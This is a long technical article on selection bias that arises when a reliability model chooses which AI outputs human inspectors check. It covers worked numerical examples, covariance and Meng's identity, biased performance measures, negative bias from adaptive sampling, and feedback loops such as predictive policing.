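# Selection bias when a learned reliability model chooses which items are checked

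## What happens when a model that predicts errors also decides what gets checked?

Selection bias is an error in an estimate that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the cases the estimate is about. For example, a telephone poll that calls only during office hours reaches too many retired people. The same error can arise in an automated system that looks for its own mistakes. A language model that answers customers' questions or labels videos produces far more items (outputs, cases or records that may each be right or wrong) than people can inspect. Its operators therefore train a second model, a reliability model, that uses an item's features to predict the probability that the item is wrong. Inspectors spend most of their time on items with high predicted probabilities of error, and engineers use the inspectors' findings to retrain the reliability model.

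When only a few items can be checked, it is sensible to let the model choose them. But its predictions then influence which items are in the checked sample, and people also use that sample for other purposes, such as estimating how often the whole system is wrong. Checking more items chosen the same way makes that estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### The loop

Step by step, the process runs like this:

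1. An item arrives with its features: the question, the answer, perhaps the confidence that the language model attached to it.
2. The reliability model turns the features into a predicted probability that the item is wrong.
3. The controller, the part of the system that decides which items to check, uses the prediction to give the item a probability of being checked, and then makes a random draw. (A controller with a hard cut-off is the special case in which the probability is always one or zero.)
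4. If the draw selects the item, an inspector finds out whether it is wrong. Otherwise the item goes out as it stands, and nobody learns whether it was wrong.
5. From time to time engineers retrain the reliability model on the checked items, and new items meet the new predictions.

A check can catch an error, and it also produces data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers go either straight to the user or into a queue for human experts. In this setup, the system gets information about an answer's accuracy only by deferring it and waiting for an expert to review it. Collecting that information uses the same limited expert time that the system is trying to save.

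Retraining makes the process a loop. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a general version in which a lightweight predictor decides which compute-intensive operations a larger system carries out, and the outcomes update the predictor. They contrast it with a static cascade, where a fast model routes each request but never receives the outcomes. A static cascade also yields a selected sample, but its selection rule doesn't change. In the loop, a distortion in one sample can alter later predictions and therefore the next sample.

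All this assumes that a check reveals the truth. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always know the correct answer, and *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor corrects every error they see. Real inspectors make mistakes, but that is a separate problem from selection bias, which would remain even if inspectors were perfect.

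*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. A compact vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text) scores content that simpler models and rules could not settle. Items whose score for low quality reaches a threshold go to human reviewers. The rest pass automatically, and reviewers see only an audit sample of them. In production, the share passing automatically rose from 20.48% under the previous module to 41.99%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. For about two-fifths of this traffic, Pinterest therefore relies mainly on audits to find out whether the model was right. Because "the model changes what gets observed", as Gao and colleagues put it, the system stores with each label whether it came from escalation or an audit, and the probability that the audit would happen. The scoring and routing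 are live, but the evidence for the retraining is weaker because Gao and colleagues simulated it on six months of production data.

Training labels can also come from items that the controller did not choose to have checked. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok labelling system that handles about 200,000 videos a day. The system accepts a model's label when the predicted probability is extreme and sends uncertain videos to human annotators. Quality staff then sample the accepted labels. Labels overturned on appeal also return as training data, and presumably the people who appeal, not the controller, determine which videos those are.

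### Notation

Write $X$ for an item's features, $Y$ for the error (1 if the item is wrong, 0 if it is right) and $A$ for the check (1 if an inspector checked the item, 0 if not). Every item has a $Y$, but the system sees it only where $A = 1$. The population is all the items the system handled, checked or not. The selection probability, which statisticians also call the propensity, is

$$e = P(A = 1 \mid \text{everything the controller knew when it decided}).$$

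When the controller uses only the features, the selection probability is a function $e(X)$. The controller fixes $e$ before the draw, so every item has a selection probability, whether or not it is checked. In an automated system, $e$ doesn't have to be estimated, because the controller computes it and can record it at the time as a logged probability.

Gibbs and colleagues' simplest algorithm audits every decision whose confidence score falls below a moving threshold, and spot-checks each decision above it with a small fixed probability $\gamma$. So $e = 1$ below the threshold and $e = \gamma$ above it. The confidence score may come from the model that made the decision or from a separate verifier.

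The papers use different notation. Gibbs and colleagues write $e$ for the error itself and $\pi$ for the selection probability. Saketos and colleagues write $A = 1$ when an expert receives the item and $Y = 1$ when the answer is *correct*.

### A running example

Suppose a system has handled 10,000 items. The reliability model rates 2,000 as risky, and 30% of those are wrong. It rates the other 8,000 as safe, and 5% of those are wrong. The controller checks each risky item with probability 0.5 and each safe item with probability 0.05.

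| Group | Items | Wrong | $e$ | Expected checks | Expected errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2,000 | 600 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Safe | 8,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 1,400 | 320 |

The true error rate is 10%. Among the checked items it is 320 out of 1,400, or 22.9%, because risky items make up a fifth of the population and more than two-thirds of the checks. (These are expected values, and any actual run would scatter around them.)

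The reliability model here is decent. Items it labels risky are six times as likely to be wrong as items it labels safe, and the inspectors find far more errors than the 140 or so they would have found in 1,400 items picked at random. Still, they miss 680 errors, and more than half of those, 380, are in the group the model labels safe. The operator cannot see this because they don't have the data in the table's "Wrong" column.

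### What one may want to know

The plainest question is how often the system is wrong overall. This is the population error rate, the average of $Y$ over all items:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i,$$

with $N$ the number of items. In the example it is 10%. A small case from language research shows how easily a reader could mistake another number for it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a review of a dataset whose labels state which meaning a word has in a given sentence. A panel of models ranked the labels by how strongly the models disagreed with them, and human reviewers looked at the 363 most suspicious. They corrected 211. That is 58%, and it is a good measure of how efficiently the panel directed the reviewers. As an error rate for the dataset it would be absurd, and the paper explicitly declines to use it that way.

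Someone deciding what to do with a single item needs a different quantity, the probability that an item with these features is wrong, $P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$. In the example, it is 30% for a risky item and 5% for a safe one. The reliability model's prediction, $m(x)$, is an estimate of it. Inspectors find 300 errors in 1,000 risky items and 20 in 400 safe ones, so the checks give the right rate for each group even though the overall figure is far off. This result depends on how the controller chose the items, and it does not always hold.

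A language model's own confidence may be a poor substitute for checking its answers. Saketos and colleagues had models generate 20 answers to each question and used the share of agreeing answers as the confidence level. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, unanimous answers were correct only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. Below unanimity, the level of agreement barely predicted accuracy. So the system has to learn the error probability at each confidence level from checked items.

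Selective checking also distorts estimates of how well the reliability model separates wrong items from right ones across the population. Two standard measures are sensitivity, the share of wrong items that the model labels risky, and specificity, the share of right items that it labels safe. In the example, the true sensitivity is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, and the true specificity is 7,600 out of 9,000, or about 84%. Among the checked items alone, sensitivity is 300 out of 320, or about 94%, and specificity is 380 out of 1,080, or about 35%. The checked items therefore make the model look much better at catching errors, and much worse at clearing right items, than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two distortions in medicine, where doctors may give the definitive test only to patients with a positive first result.

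Performance estimates can fail even more badly than that. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would go on to have a narrowed artery reopened or bypassed. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients. These scores are not directly comparable, because untested patients have no arterial diagnosis and Schubert and colleagues had to use major cardiac events within 30 days instead. But noise alone in this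 substitute outcome would pull the scores towards 0.5, not below it.

Checks can also bias a comparison between models. The word-sense paper notes that its reviewers could change a label only where the panel disputed it, so every correction moved the label towards a reading that at least one panel model preferred. This gives systems that resemble the panel an advantage on the corrected labels that they would not have gained from a random audit.

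Another option is to judge the reliability model and the controller together, as Gibbs and colleagues do using the fraction of all errors that go unaudited. They aim to keep this fraction below a chosen limit. In the running example it is 68%. Its denominator is the total number of errors, so estimating it is hindered by the same missing column as estimating $\mu$.

### The same structure under other names

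Several fields dealt with this kind of selection long before language models existed. Survey statisticians often deliberately sample with unequal probabilities, for example by including large firms more often than small ones. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general theory of such samples in 1952.

In medicine this problem is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard analysis of it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men below it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognized verification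 bias in 26% of them. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%.

Active learning is one of two related problems in machine learning. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label so that it can learn from fewer of them. This is close to choosing which items to check, but an active learner can query any example in its pool, and it does so to learn. Gao and colleagues stress that Pinterest gets labels only through escalation and a limited number of audits after deployment.

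The other related problem is selective labels, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named and formalized in machine learning in 2017. The usual example is a judge's bail decision, where whether a defendant reoffends before trial can be observed only if the judge releases that defendant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same sequence for an automated decision-maker such as a lender, who observes an applicant's features, computes a score, and learns the outcome only if the score clears a threshold. Accepted applicants are the ones who looked good, so if the score is useful, their default rate is lower than the rate would be among all applicants. In the running example, the selection runs in the opposite direction. The inspector sees mostly items that looked bad, so the observed error rate is too high.

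These fields also differ in how much is known about $e$. A survey designer sets the selection probabilities before fieldwork starts. A judge or doctor decides case by case, partly on impressions that are never recorded, and does not record a probability. When an automated controller selects items at random, the probabilities are known, as in a survey, provided that its engineers save them.

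## Why are estimates from the checked items biased, and when are they not?

A short calculation gives the gap between the error rate among checked items and the true error rate. A version of it also shows when the reliability model's own predictions remain valid under selective checking.

### The gap between the checked rate and the true rate

Number the items from 1 to $N$, and let item $i$ have selection probability $e_i$ and error $Y_i$. Averaged over many repetitions of the random draws, inspectors make $\sum e_i$ checks and find $\sum e_i Y_i$ errors. Write $E[\cdot]$ for an average over the population. The error rate among checked items is then about

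$$\frac{\sum_i e_i Y_i}{\sum_i e_i} = \frac{E[eY]}{E[e]}.$$

The covariance of $e$ and $Y$, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is $\mathrm{Cov}(e,Y) = E[eY] - E[e]\,E[Y]$. Since $E[Y]$ is the population error rate $\mu$, subtracting it gives

$$\frac{E[eY]}{E[e]} - \mu = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e, Y)}{E[e]}.$$

(I.e. the gap is the covariance divided by the average selection probability. The word "about" is there because the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages, but with hundreds of checks the difference is negligible.)

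In the running example, $E[e]$ is 1,400 expected checks out of 10,000 items, or 0.14. $E[eY]$ is 320 expected errors found out of 10,000, or 0.032. The covariance is therefore $0.032 - 0.14 \times 0.10 = 0.018$, and the gap between the 22.9% error rate among checked items and the true 10% is $0.018 / 0.14$, or 12.9 percentage points.

The gap is zero if every item has the same selection probability, however low, or if the probabilities vary for reasons unrelated to errors, such as more inspectors working on Mondays. But a controller is supposed to send inspectors to the items that are wrong, so a good one produces a large covariance between selection probability and error, which biases the estimate.

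Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer questionnaires, with $e$ as a person's probability of responding. Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* credits the formula to Jelke Bethlehem and tests it on people whose true answers were already known. In a mail survey in the Swedish city of Solna, 41% responded. According to tax records, the average income was about 352,000 kronor for everyone sampled and about 383,000 for the respondents. In a second survey, of a university psychology department, only 28% responded, but respondents and nonrespondents had almost identical average salaries. The second survey had only 23 respondents, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the formula, which implies that a low response rate doesn't by itself bias the average if responding is unrelated to the quantity of interest.

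### Why more checks don't help

Suppose the operator in the running example doubles the checking budget, raising the selection probabilities to 1 for risky items and 0.1 for safe ones. The covariance and the average selection probability both double, so the gap stays at 12.9 points.

Suppose the system handles more items and the number of checks grows in proportion. With 1,400 checks, the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 20.7% to 25.1%. With 140,000 checks, it runs from about 22.6% to 23.1%. Neither interval contains the true error rate of 10%, but the narrower one looks more trustworthy, so more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's name for this problem, the Big Data Paradox.

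Meng also published an exact identity for the error of a single sample, with no averaging over repeated draws:

$$\text{sample rate} - \mu = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population that inspectors checked, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ in the population. Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across all items, between being in the sample and being wrong. If the draws in the running example exactly match their expected values, the three factors are 0.173, 2.48 and 0.3, and their product is again 12.9 points.

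In a large population, even a tiny correlation can make an estimate much less accurate. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives Meng's example from the 2016 American election, where a sample of 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of the electorate, would estimate Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 people who all answered truthfully. Flygare and Hedlin report that Meng's estimates of the correlation for Trump voters centred on -0.005. With $f = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, that gives an error of about 2.5 percentage points, the same as the standard error of a random sample of 400.

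The correlation in the running example is more than thirty times as large. By the same arithmetic, the raw error rate from its 1,400 checks is about as accurate as the rate from five or six items picked at random.

### When the model has every feature that affects selection

The reliability model doesn't average over all items. It estimates the error rate among items with particular features, so the relevant question is whether there is a gap within such a group. If the controller bases the selection probability only on the features $X$, then all items with the same features have the same $e$. Within the group, the covariance is zero, and

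$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x).$$

This is why the checks in the running example gave the correct rates of 30% for risky items and 5% for safe ones. Using the reliability model's own score to choose which items to check did not bias these rates, because the score is computed from the features.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) calls this condition selection on observables and pairs it with positivity, the requirement that every kind of item has a selection probability above zero. If the controller never checked safe items, we could not tell from the data whether a prediction of 0% or 50% for them was correct. In machine learning, selection on observables is a form of covariate shift, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines as a change in the mix of features while the relationship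 between features and outcomes stays the same.

Selective checking still makes predictions noisier for rarely checked kinds of items, because the model has few examples of them. The model also has to be flexible enough to represent the true error rate for every kind of item.

### When the model is too simple

Suppose a system produces equal numbers of short, medium and long answers, and 20% of the short, 5% of the medium and 20% of the long answers are wrong. The controller checks short answers with probability 0.05 and the others with probability 0.5. Selection depends only on length, which is an input to the model, so a model that estimates a separate error rate for each length will get all three right.

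Now suppose the model can only fit a straight line, with length coded as 0, 1 and 2. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the line with the smallest total squared error over the training examples:

| Length | True error rate | Line fitted to a random sample | Line fitted to the checked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Medium | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Long | 20% | 15% | 18% |

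A straight line can't fit a rate that falls and then rises, so a linear model is poor even when fitted to a random sample. The checked items include ten medium answers and ten long answers for every short one, so the line fits the medium and long answers fairly well, but its predictions for short answers are off by 20 points. A controller that acted on these predictions would check short answers even less often.

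Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, tried to work out which learning methods are affected by selection that depends only on the features. When training data are plentiful, the output of what she called a "local" method depends only on the error probability at each combination of features, so selection doesn't affect it. The output of a "global" method also depends on how common each combination is, which selection changes.

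She classed logistic regression, which models the probability directly, and the hard-margin support vector machine as local. The hard-margin machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap, so the boundary depends on the examples nearest the gap and not on how many others lie behind them. The soft-margin version tolerates some misclassified examples and adds up penalties for them. It is global because crowded regions contribute more penalties. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, and decision trees, which choose their splits according to how mixed the classes are, were also global in her classification.

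Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. She made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, and tested on everyone. As the training set grew, logistic regression on the biased data caught up with logistic regression on unbiased data, but the soft-margin support vector machine did not catch up. Adding biased data raised the error rate of naive Bayes. Decision trees did very well, although she had classified them as sensitive to selection bias. She suggested that selection distorts the choice of splits but not the class estimates at the ends of the branches.

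Fan, Davidson, Zadrozny and colleagues later revised the scheme in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that no method is local or global in itself. Selection on features does no lasting harm if the method can represent the true relationship, but it can if the method cannot. In artificial data where a single feature determined the class probabilities, naive Bayes was unaffected by selection on another feature. Their argument fits the straight-line example, where logistic regression with length as its only feature would also fail because its curve can only rise or only fall.

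Their real-data evidence against logistic regression is weaker than their argument. They trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of newsgroups, using earlier posts for training and later posts for testing, and compared the results with a random split. With the date split, a decision tree's error on one pair rose from 10.5% to 20.3%. But logistic regression's error changed by at most half a percentage point on each of the six pairs, and on four of them it was slightly lower with the date split. A date split is also an imperfect test, because the connection between words and topics may change over time.

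So a simple model can be badly wrong in the rarely checked region, but that doesn't mean it will be. Greater flexibility reduces the risk without abolishing it. Kimura and Hino cite work from 2023 showing that reweighting the training data can be necessary even for non-parametric models, which don't assume a fixed formula, if they are still misspecified. (Whether reweighting is worthwhile for the large models now in use is a separate question, taken up later.)

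### When selection uses information the model lacks

A more flexible model does not help if the controller chooses items using information that the reliability model lacks. Suppose a tool, such as a code checker, attached a warning of a possible fault to 800 of the 8,000 safe items in the running example. Of the items with warnings, 32% are wrong, compared with only 2% of the other 7,200. The controller uses the warnings to decide which items to check, but the warning is not among the reliability model's features, so the model rates all 8,000 items as equally safe.

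| Safe-looking items | Items | Wrong | $e$ | Expected checks | Expected errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 800 | 256 | 0.41 | 328 | 105.0 |
| No warning | 7,200 | 144 | 0.01 | 72 | 1.4 |
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 0.05 on average | 400 | 106.4 |

The number of checks and the true error rate of 5% are the same as before, but 106.4 of the 400 checked items, or 26.6%, are wrong. The covariance formula, applied within the safe-looking group, gives the same difference of 21.6 percentage points, since $0.0108 / 0.05 = 0.216$. The unchecked items have an error rate of about 3.9%.

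If engineers retrain the model on these checks, it will estimate error rates of 26.6% for safe-looking items and 30% for risky ones, losing nearly all of its ability to tell the groups apart. If the controller had checked only the safe-looking items with warnings, the model's estimate for safe-looking items would have been 32%, and it would have wrongly ranked them as riskier than the risky ones.

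Schubert and colleagues use this kind of reversal to explain why their heart models scored worse than chance on untested patients. Some disease does not show up on an electrocardiogram (ECG). If a patient's ECG looks normal, a doctor will probably order an invasive test only if something else is concerning, such as bad symptoms or a blood result. Patients with normal ECGs who get the test therefore have an unusually high rate of disease that the ECG doesn't show, and a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a danger sign.

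Schubert and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 70% of disease is invisible to the model and testing depends strongly on an outside clinical signal. With the visible signal spread evenly across patients, their formulas give a disease rate among tested patients of 75% for those with the most reassuring input and 56% for those with the most alarming one. Among untested patients, the rates are 14% and 56%. They calculated the model's predictions from known probabilities instead of fitting them to data, so the reversal among tested patients can't come from a small sample or a bad fit.

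They also tested the explanation on real patients. They trained models on an angiography cohort from Chongqing, China, using different diagnoses as the target, and applied them to untested emergency patients at another hospital. Among the untested patients, models trained on kinds of heart attack that are visible on an ECG reached an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reached only 0.310, so it tended to rank patients in the wrong order. The outcome was again a substitute, cardiac events within 30 days, but the difference between targets is what we would expect if the explanation is right.

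Giving the reliability model the warning as a feature would fix the bias in the warning example. The model would then learn 32% and 2%, because the selection probability is constant within each group. Zadrozny likewise recommends that the model's inputs include every variable that affects selection, even one that has no direct effect on the outcome. Recorded selection probabilities can also be used to correct the overall estimate, as described in a later section.

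Both remedies require someone to know that the warning mattered. Ulichney and Coston note that selection on observables can't be tested directly from the observed data, because the outcomes that would refute it are missing. Engineers can list the inputs to their own controller, but the list may be incomplete if checks can start outside the controller, as when a user complains or an inspector opens an item on a hunch.

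### Which performance measures go wrong

A reliability model's evaluation can be misleading even when the model's predictions are correct. Zadrozny points out that evaluation always averages over many kinds of items, so selection affects it even when it doesn't affect training. She considers correcting the evaluation more important than correcting the training.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) examined which performance measures are biased under which kind of selection. They simulated 10,000 cases with two features and gave the model the exact formula that generated the outcomes, so its probabilities were correct. They then hid some outcomes in five ways. In the table, precision is the share of predicted positives that are positive, and calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

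| Outcomes more likely to be observed | Sensitivity and specificity | AUROC | Precision | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Cases hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Cases easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| Negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 | Predictions look too high |
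| Positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Predictions look too low |

When selection depended on the features, it biased every measure of how well the model separates positives from negatives. Calibration stayed correct because the observed outcomes were still representative among cases with the same predicted probability. When selection depended on the outcome itself, calibration was wrong, but sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stayed correct. Sensitivity is computed only from positives, and if every positive has the same chance of being observed, the observed positives are a fair sample of them. Precision was wrong under both kinds of selection because it is computed from both positives and negatives. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, stayed correct when selection depended on the outcome, but only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal.

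The reassuring result for calibration depends on the model being right. In the warning example, all safe-looking items have the same predicted probability, but their selection probabilities and error rates differ greatly. A model that correctly predicts 5% for them would look far too optimistic on the checked items.

Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three laboratory tests, and simulated an alert advising doctors not to order a test whose result was predictable. If doctors follow the alerts, the easy cases disappear from the data. The AUROC on the remaining cases was up to 20% below the true value, although the models hadn't changed. They warn that a hospital might scrap a successful model for this reason.

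A controller looking for errors usually checks the highest-scoring items. In *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, Cook (2016) simulated this by drawing 1,000 cases and keeping the 500 that a classifier scored highest. The classifier's AUROC was 0.830 on random data but 0.719 on the selected cases, because the low-scoring cases that it would have ranked correctly were missing.

Cook also used one classifier to choose the cases and a second, unrelated one to rank them. Both had an AUROC of 0.830 on random data, but the second had an AUROC of 0.936 on the chosen cases. In that simulation, the two scores together almost determined the outcome. A case that the first classifier scored highly would usually be negative only if the second scored it very low, which made the chosen cases easier for the second classifier to rank. When Cook selected on the sum of the two scores instead, the AUROC fell to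 0.683. An engineer who compares a new reliability model with the old one, using only checks that the old one chose, could therefore find a large difference between two equally good models.

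## What happens when the model keeps retraining on its own choices?

When the model retrains on the results of the checks it chose, the selection probabilities no longer stay fixed, and underestimates of risk last longer than overestimates. If the model overestimates a group's risk, the controller sends inspectors there, they find fewer errors than predicted, and retraining lowers the estimate. But the controller rarely or never checks a group whose risk the model underestimates, so the model gets few or none of the results that would raise the estimate.

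Wang and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in their loop and note that adding randomness does not necessarily help. Their controller draws at random from the candidate operations whose scores reach a threshold, so a candidate below the threshold has zero probability of being selected.

### A group that the controller abandons

Suppose 10% of the items in a group are wrong, and the controller stops checking any group whose estimated error rate is below 5% after at least ten checks. The first ten checks find no errors with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. In that case, the estimate is 0%, and the controller never checks the group again.

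The controller may still abandon a group that it kept after the first ten checks. One error in ten gives an estimate of 10%, but if the next eleven checks find no errors, the estimate falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the controller applies its rule after every further check, it has a 47% chance of abandoning the group within 21 checks and about a 51% chance of ever doing so. Nearly all the risk comes early because a short run of error-free checks changes the estimate more when there are few earlier results.

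This rule ought to drop a group with an error rate of 2%. But with probability 17%, exactly one of the group's first ten items is wrong, so the estimate is 10%, five times the true rate, and the controller keeps checking. With probability 80%, the next eleven checks find no errors and the controller drops the group. Overestimating the safe group's error rate therefore usually wastes eleven checks, but if the controller underestimates the risky group's rate, it misses every error that group produces from then on.

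A larger checking budget doesn't help the group that the model has stopped selecting, because none of the new checks go to it. An exploration floor, which gives every item a minimum probability of selection, would eventually result in checks on that group again.

### Why the averages lean downward

When the controller selects only on features, the checks within a group give the right error rate. With retraining, each new check still has a 10% chance of finding an error, which is the group's true rate. But the number of checks now depends on what the earlier ones found, and this biases the group's average.

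Suppose the controller decides once, after ten checks, and gives each surviving group 90 more. An abandoned group stays at 0%. A surviving group has an average of 1.54 errors in its first ten checks and 9 in the next 90, so its estimate averages 10.5%. Since 35% of groups are stuck at zero, the average estimate over many such groups is 6.9%. (Pooling all the checks would give the correct 10% if every group has that rate, because abandoned groups contribute few checks to the pool. But the controller acts on the separate estimates.)

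Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under two quite general conditions. They consider a procedure that repeatedly uses the results so far to choose which of several sources to sample. The first condition is that if the procedure would choose a source with a given average, it would also choose it with a higher average from the same number of samples. The second is that when the procedure doesn't choose a source, that source's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected average from each source is at or below the true mean, and equals it only if the number of samples from the source doesn't depend on its own results.

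A controller that favours groups with high observed error rates meets the first condition. If early checks happen to find too many errors in a group, the controller sends more inspectors, and their results pull the group's average back down. If early checks find too few, the group gets fewer inspectors and its average tends to stay low.

The smallest example in the paper can be worked out by hand. There are two groups with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Each gets one check, and a third check goes to whichever group had more errors, with ties going to the first. The biases in the two averages are

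$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

If both true rates are 10%, the expected averages are 9.55% and 5.95%. The second group's average falls much further below the true rate because that group gets the third check only if its first check found an error and the other group's did not.

Nie and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the winner's curse, the tendency to overrate whichever option looks best. The highest observed error rate at any moment is probably an overestimate, but the group it belongs to varies from run to run, and each group's estimate is too low when averaged over all runs.

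Their simulations used two sources with true means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. A greedy rule, which always samples the source with the highest average so far, still had a bias of about -0.2 after 1,000 rounds. A rule that chose at random a tenth of the time had a similar bias in the first few rounds, but almost none over long runs.

One correction is to take two samples at each step, using the first to steer the procedure and the second only for estimation. The second set is unbiased, but it contains only half the data. Weighting each result by one over its selection probability also removed the bias. In experiments of 8 to 40 rounds, however, it increased the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the raw averages. (Confidence intervals under a changing policy are a further problem, taken up later.)

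Organizational researchers had already described this pattern in human learning. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They used it to explain caution and resistance to change, which people often see as traits of a person or an organization. In their account, learners repeat whatever has succeeded and so never discover that an option with a bad start was better than it looked.

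Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, cites experiments in which the effect explains patterns in risk-taking, and work that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The effect can also distort online reviews. If shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, a bad average lasts longer than a good one.

Earlier theory assumed that a bad impression leads to complete avoidance. Denrell shows that the bias remains even when a bad impression only makes later samples smaller. In the example above, if the controller gives the groups with no errors ten more checks instead of none, the average estimate rises from 6.9% to 8.6%, which is still too low. An exploration floor can therefore ensure that a group keeps being checked and still leave its raw average biased.

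### When the system counts only the errors it finds

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a loop that goes wrong even without the bad luck involved in the case of the abandoned group. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. Officers add the incidents they discover to those records, but they can discover incidents only where the software sends them.

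Ensign and colleagues' model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls in two colours, one colour per area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of each colour settles at a random value, and if the urn started with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Visits can therefore end up split unevenly between areas with the same crime rate. If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every visit. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second area ends up with all the visits, although Ensign and colleagues want visits to be proportional to crime, which would give it about 52%.

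This happens because the software uses incident counts without dividing by the number of visits. An area with twice as many visits produces twice as many records at the same crime rate, so extra visits look like extra crime.

The same thing would happen in the running example if the operator allocated each round's 1,400 checks in proportion to the errors found in the last round:

| Round | Checks of risky items | Checks of safe items | Errors found in risky items | Errors found in safe items |
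|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,312 | 88 | 394 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,385 | 15 | 415 | 1 |

These are rounded expected values for a fresh batch with the same mix of items each round. By the third round the safe group has almost vanished from the records, although it still contains 40% of the errors. Anyone who plans checks from a list of past errors risks this failure. Training the reliability model on the clean checks as well as the errors avoids it, because the model would still estimate error rates of 30% and 5%.

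Information from outside the loop helps a lot. Ensign and colleagues add incidents that residents report, which don't depend on where the officer went. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the area with the 11% crime rate gets 53.6% of the patrols under their formula, close to the ideal 52.4%. For an automated system, appeals and user complaints could serve the same purpose. But the formula depends on reports tracking the true crime rate in every area, and Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

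Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If the officer goes to area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, the system discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Each area then adds records at 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate, so the visit frequencies cancel out. The system keeps the reported incidents. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of the Horvitz–Thompson method from survey statistics, which weights records instead of discarding them.

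Simulations of drug crime in Oakland, California, tested this fix using data from Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The police records contained 609 incidents for the busiest region and 7 for another chosen at random. Estimates based on public-health data were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day. When updated only on discovered incidents, the urn model sent all patrols to the first region. With the fix, the share sent there settled near the correct 61%. The fix also worked on PredPol, a commercial system, without changes to its internal workings. PredPol's allocations had varied wildly between runs, but after its inputs were filtered, they fluctuated around the correct share, still with some noise. All these simulations assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, so they show that the fix corrects for where patrols go but not for what officers notice there.

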